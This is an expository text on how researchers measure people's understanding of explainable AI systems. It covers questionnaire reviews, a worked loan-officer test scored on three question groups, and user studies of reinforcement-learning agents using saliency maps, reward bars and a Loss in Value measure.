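Ratings are still worth collecting because they may show who will ask for help and who will act without checking. Rong and colleagues recommend using them alongside tests. An officer with a high rating and a low score needs more urgent attention than one who knows she is confused.

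### How researchers measure understanding in practice

*An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* found no standard questionnaire for perceived understanding. In the studies it reviewed, researchers typically asked people how much they agreed with one or more statements about their understanding. Several studies used only one statement, such as "I understand the algorithm" or "I understand what the system is thinking". The review lists questionnaires made up for a single study as a common pitfall. It gathered studies by following references and adding search terms along the way, so it is better evidence of what researchers do than of how often they do it.

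*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024), a more systematic review, covers 73 papers with 77 user studies, of which 31 measured understanding of the system and 46 measured trust. Only 19 of the 73 papers used an evaluation framework, such as a questionnaire or scale, that another study in the sample also used. Even these were not always comparable. Four studies used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which originally had nine items and three possible ratings. Two of them used eight items with five ratings, one used five items with seven ratings, and one gave no details. The scale's creators define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system, so a high score cannot replace a test of whether they do.

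These differences make it hard to combine results. If one study finds that an explanation increases trust and another finds that it does not, the cause may be different participants, different systems or just different questions. Another problem is that in 33 of the 77 studies, the participants were not the people the system was intended for.

Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*. They reviewed 65 user studies published up to 2023 and checked whether anyone had validated the questionnaires, which means testing whether they measure what they are supposed to. They found that 5 of the 18 questionnaires about understanding were validated, and 4 of the 28 about trust were at least partly validated. Only 26 of the 65 studies measured whether the explanation itself was useful or satisfying, although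 every system provided one. The field as a whole may do worse, because the review excluded papers that did not clearly report what they had measured.

Mangold and colleagues recommend validated questionnaires and standard procedures, which would make studies easier to compare. But a validated questionnaire about understanding still measures how well people feel they understand. Mangold and colleagues themselves define understandability as how easy people *perceive* the system to be to understand. An auditor who has never heard of the exception could truthfully agree with "It is easy to follow what the system does", an item they quote from one such questionnaire.

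Tests of understanding can't all use the same questions, since a question about three missed payments is no use for a music recommender. The lack of many shared frameworks is therefore less worrying for tests than for ratings. Researchers can still agree to include a group without explanations, test people before and after, balance the answers and publish each person's score. This would make results easier to compare, even between a study about loans and one about music.

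## Working out which kind of understanding the scores show

Suppose two loan officers take a test of 30 questions on the bank's rule. Ruth gets 18 right and Omar gets 20. Their totals are similar, but Ruth is good at predicting what happens to ordinary applicants, while Omar is good at working out what would have changed the decision on applicant A. The examiner can see this difference only by marking each group of questions separately.

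### Reading the three scores together

The test has three groups of ten yes-or-no questions. The right answer is "yes" for half the questions in each group, so someone who guesses will get about 5 out of 10 in each.

Ten questions are about ordinary applicants, such as high earners with clean records. Ten are about unusual applicants, who come in pairs like B and D. Both have an income of 10 and five years in the job, but D gets the loan with two missed payments and B is refused with three. The other ten are about A. The officers have read the bank's letter explaining her refusal, and each question is whether a certain change would have got her the loan. An income of 4.4, for example, would not have been enough, because she would have scored only 8.8 − 3 = 5.8.

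A third officer, Nina, also takes the test.

| Officer | Ordinary applicants | Unusual applicants | A's case | Likely understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 4 | 5 | Functional |
| Omar | 6 | 5 | 9 | Local |
| Nina | 9 | 9 | 9 | Global |

Ruth's score of 4 is easy to interpret because the unusual applicants come in pairs. Someone who thinks a high income is always enough will approve both B and D and get one of them right. If all ten applicants had been exceptions to the usual pattern, someone who relied on that pattern would have scored close to 0, and a 4 would have meant that Ruth knew some of the exceptions.

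Omar's 6 on ordinary applicants shows how narrow his understanding is. If he had assumed that the bank scores everyone the way it scored A, he would probably have got about 9, 5 and 9, because that assumption is wrong only for the exception. A clerk who has picked up the exception from past decisions but doesn't know the weights might get 9, 9 and 5.

With ten questions in each group, only a large gap between two scores is good evidence of a difference in understanding. Someone with a 75 per cent chance of answering any question correctly still has an 11 per cent chance of getting at least 9 right in one group and at most 6 in the other. The chance of getting at least 9 in one and at most 4 in the other is only about 1 per cent. The gap between Ruth's 9 and 4 is therefore much better evidence than the gap between Omar's 9 and 6.

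Each pattern also has other possible explanations, and a follow-up question can often decide between them.

| Officer | Another explanation | Follow-up | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | She knows about lending in general, not about this bank | Two applicants differ only in that one owns her home. Does that help her? | "Yes" suggests general knowledge, because this bank ignores housing |
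| Ruth | She guessed well | Ten new ordinary applicants | Another 9 would make luck very unlikely |
| Omar | He read the answers in the letter | New questions about A, with the letter out of sight | A much lower score suggests that he needed the letter |
| Omar | He memorised the letter's list of changes | Would A have got the loan with two missed payments and four years in the job? | "Yes" is right (8 − 6 + 4 = 6), and the list does not include it |
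| Nina | She memorised a list of conditions for approval | If each missed payment cost two points instead of three, would A get the loan? Would B? | A would (8 − 2 = 6) and B would not, which the list can't show |
| Nina | She had the rule on her screen | New applicants, with the rule out of sight | A high score shows that she remembers the rule |

Since people can guess the answer to a yes-or-no follow-up, the examiner should ask for a reason or use several questions of the same type. Some alternative explanations may not matter for the job. If Nina is an auditor who always has the rule in front of her, it makes little difference whether she can remember it. Her three 9s also don't show that she knows what the rule is for, so the examiner still needs to ask her that.

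### When people describe a system better but predict it no better

Ruth, Omar and Nina only had to say what the bank would decide. Many researchers also ask people to describe how a system works. The two tasks gave different results in an experiment that Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) report in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*.

In the study, 124 people watched an AI agent play a simple war game. None were computer science students or had taken an AI course. The agent controlled a tank, and at each of 14 decisions it had to attack something in one of the map's four quarters. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them when it or its friends suffered damage. It had learned by reinforcement learning, playing many games and using the results to improve its estimates of how many points each action would bring.

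The researchers divided people into four groups of about 30:

- One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's estimates.
- One group saw reward bars, which show how many future points the agent expected from each possible attack, broken down by type, such as damage to enemy forts.
- One group saw both.
- One group saw neither.

At each decision, people predicted what the agent would attack and gave a reason. They saw its choice and any explanation only afterwards, so they could not copy the answer. After the last decision, they described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four ideas worth 25 points each: the agent behaves consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

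People who saw both explanations scored higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005), by about 23 points judging from the paper's statistics. Neither explanation alone produced a reliable improvement over no explanation, but with groups this small, a moderate improvement could easily have gone undetected. When the researchers combined the groups, people who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than people who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was inconclusive (p = 0.086).

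People also learned different things from the two explanations. Eight people noticed that the agent gave too much weight to avoiding harm to its own side, and all of them had seen the reward bars. Fifteen noticed that it changed its behaviour when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen the maps.

The group with both explanations was not reliably better at predicting the agent's choices. At three of the 14 decisions, it was the least accurate of the four groups, and the group with no explanations was the most accurate. Anderson and colleagues think that people with both explanations had too much to take in. These participants saw 24 reward bars, each with five saliency maps. At every decision, having both explanations added more time than the sum of what the maps and the bars each added alone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019),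 an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that this group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. The comparison of times is not quite fair, because people with both explanations had up to four times as many maps to look at as people with only maps.

The reasons people gave at the sixth decision suggest another explanation. One person who had seen both explanations thought the agent attacks enemies with more health, and predicted the wrong target. A person who had seen neither correctly expected it to attack the enemy with the least health. Yet people earned points for mentioning the preference for healthier targets in their descriptions, because it was true of the agent in general. It gave the wrong answer in this case, much as "high earners get loans" does for applicant B.

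The evidence that the combination made predictions worse is weak. If all four groups had predicted equally well, each would still have come last at three or four of the 14 decisions by chance. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the predictions and found no significant difference between the groups, even with measures that gave partial credit for near misses. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that an explanation can clearly improve people's descriptions without detectably improving their predictions.

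Researchers should report the two scores separately, because an average would hide the difference between them. Someone who describes a system well but predicts its behavior badly may know the general rule but not its exceptions, or may apply the rule too slowly. Giving her similar cases without a time limit would help show which explanation is right.

Good descriptions can also come from prior knowledge. Among people who saw no explanations, those with at least ten hours' experience of similar games tended to describe the agent better (a correlation of 0.44) but were hardly better at predicting its actions (0.09). Experienced players may know how a sensible agent generally plays without knowing what this one would do next.

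### Giving credit for near misses

Marking predictions only as right or wrong can hide what people know, especially when a system has many possible outputs. Koujalgi and colleagues also had 86 people predict an agent's moves in a larger version of noughts and crosses, where players try to get four in a row on a board of 36 squares. For one move, only three people chose the right square, but 62 per cent chose the same wrong square, which was one of the four the agent rated highest.

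To give credit for near misses, Koujalgi and colleagues proposed several measures, including Loss in Value. It uses the agent's own estimates of how good each move is:

loss in value = agent's value for the move it chose − agent's value for the move the person predicted

In the war game, for example, the agent's values for its four options at the first decision were 31, −28, −284 and −313 points. It chose the option worth 31.

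| Value of the predicted option | Right or wrong | Loss in value |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Right | 31 − 31 = 0 |
| −28 | Wrong | 31 − (−28) = 59 |
| −284 | Wrong | 31 − (−284) = 315 |
| −313 | Wrong | 31 − (−313) = 344 |

Predicting the second-best option is a much smaller mistake than predicting the worst one. Ranking the options would show that too, but it wouldn't show that the gap between second and third place is more than four times the gap between first and second.

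Hamid, Dodge and colleagues used the measure in *Loss in Value* (2025), a study of 69 people with no background in AI. Everyone watched an agent play three games of four-in-a-row and predicted 17 of its moves. The value of a move was the agent's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. One group of 34 used the original version of the agent's explanations, and the other 35 people used a version that its designers had revised to suit a wider range of users.

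The researchers compared charts of the results for 17 moves. Right-or-wrong marking showed a difference between the versions on only one move, while Loss in Value showed visible differences on six. The revised version did better on three of those six and worse on the other three, so an overall average would have hidden much of its effect.

To see who had benefited, the researchers then separated out people with at least three of five habits, such as avoiding risks with technology and gathering a lot of information before acting. The designers had revised the explanations mainly for these more cautious users. Loss in Value showed a difference between the two versions on all six moves for the cautious users and on four for everyone else. Right-or-wrong marking showed a difference on only three moves for the cautious users and two for everyone else. On one move, the revised version helped the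 cautious users and made no difference to the others. On another, it made the cautious users' predictions worse, while the others did well with both versions.

Women's predictions were also significantly closer than men's with both versions when scored by Loss in Value, but not when marked right or wrong. Hamid and colleagues conclude that the explanations served men less well. But everyone in the study received explanations, so the women may simply have been better at predicting the agent. The comparisons between cautious and other users are also tentative, because the groups were small and the researchers judged the comparisons from charts.

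Right-or-wrong marking was more informative than the study suggests. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024), a longer paper on the same experiment, reports that on one of the six moves, 20 of the 34 people with the original version predicted correctly, compared with only 8 of the 35 with the revised version. Loss in Value shows how far off the wrong answers were, but researchers should also report the number of right answers for each question.

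The longer paper attributes the worse predictions to a new display of the agent's five best options for its previous move. This list was a useful guide to the next move unless the opponent had just changed the situation. The correct square was not on the list for the move that only 8 of the 35 people with the revised version got right. Ten of the 35 chose a square that was on the list, compared with five people with the original version. The display therefore probably explains only part of the difference.

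People with the revised version also scored higher on their descriptions of the agent, averaging 129 compared with 109 for the original version, but the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.049). People who wrote more also had an advantage, since they could earn points for the same idea more than once. Some of the gain may have come from reading the screen. For example, people with the revised version were more likely to say that the agent picks moves with high scores, and their screen listed those scores. Their predictions were slightly worse on average, but not significantly (p = 0.089).

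Loss in Value depends on the system's own estimates, which can be a poor guide to how serious a misunderstanding is. At the bank, an examiner could measure a wrong prediction by how far the applicant's score was from the cut-off. Predicting that A would get the loan would then be a small mistake, because she was only one point short. But this doesn't work for B, who scored 10 points above the cut-off and was still refused, because the score doesn't measure how badly someone has misunderstood the exception. For a yes-or-no decision with exceptions, separate marks for ordinary and unusual cases are more useful.

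### Separate kinds or degrees of one ability

Ruth, Omar and Nina may have different amounts of the same kind of understanding, rather than different kinds. Functional understanding would then be a little understanding of the system, local understanding somewhat more, and global understanding the most. Páez's claim that local understanding is global understanding on a smaller scale supports part of this view.

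If all the questions test one ability, the order of difficulty of the groups of questions should be the same for everyone, so people who do well on the hard questions should also do well on the easy ones. An explanation that improves one score should tend to improve the others too, unless they are already close to the maximum or still at the level of guessing.

Ruth and Omar don't match this description. Ruth found the questions about ordinary applicants much easier than those about A, while Omar found them harder. If many people showed these opposite patterns on repeated tests, a single ability could not explain their scores.

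Even then, the reason might only be that people know different things, as in Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's weak thesis about mechanistic and functional understanding. Showing that people also understand in different ways would take further evidence, for example that people who have learned the same facts still reason differently with them.

Some of the reported results could be explained by differences in a single ability. In Bo and colleagues' house-price experiment, people who had learned from local explanations did worse than those with two-part explanations only when estimating prices for the larger houses from memory, by about $105,000 on average. They may simply have learned less, since that difference would show most on the hardest questions.

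The studies that compare descriptions with predictions are harder to explain if describing a system is just a more difficult test of the same ability as predicting it. In the war game, and less clearly in the study of four in a row, better explanations improved people's descriptions but not their predictions. In the experiments by Popowski and colleagues and by Baer and colleagues, by contrast, some people predicted a system well but described it wrongly. If both tasks tested the same ability, people who described a system better should also have predicted it better, unless the prediction questions were too easy or too hard to show the difference.

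These results suggest that tests of understanding measure more than one thing, but they don't show that there are exactly three. The studies used different people and systems, and the distinction between describing and predicting doesn't match the one between global, local and functional understanding. None of the studies asked the same people separate questions about ordinary cases, unusual cases and one explained case.

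The bank could run such a test with its new loan officers. It would show half of them a hundred past decisions without reasons, and spend the same time explaining a few refusals to the other half. Everyone would then answer all three groups of questions, including some about a refusal that both halves had seen but only the second had heard explained. If understanding is a single ability, the half that does better on the explained refusal should do at least as well as the other half on ordinary applicants. If it does clearly worse, the two halves have learned different things, and a single score can't describe what they know.
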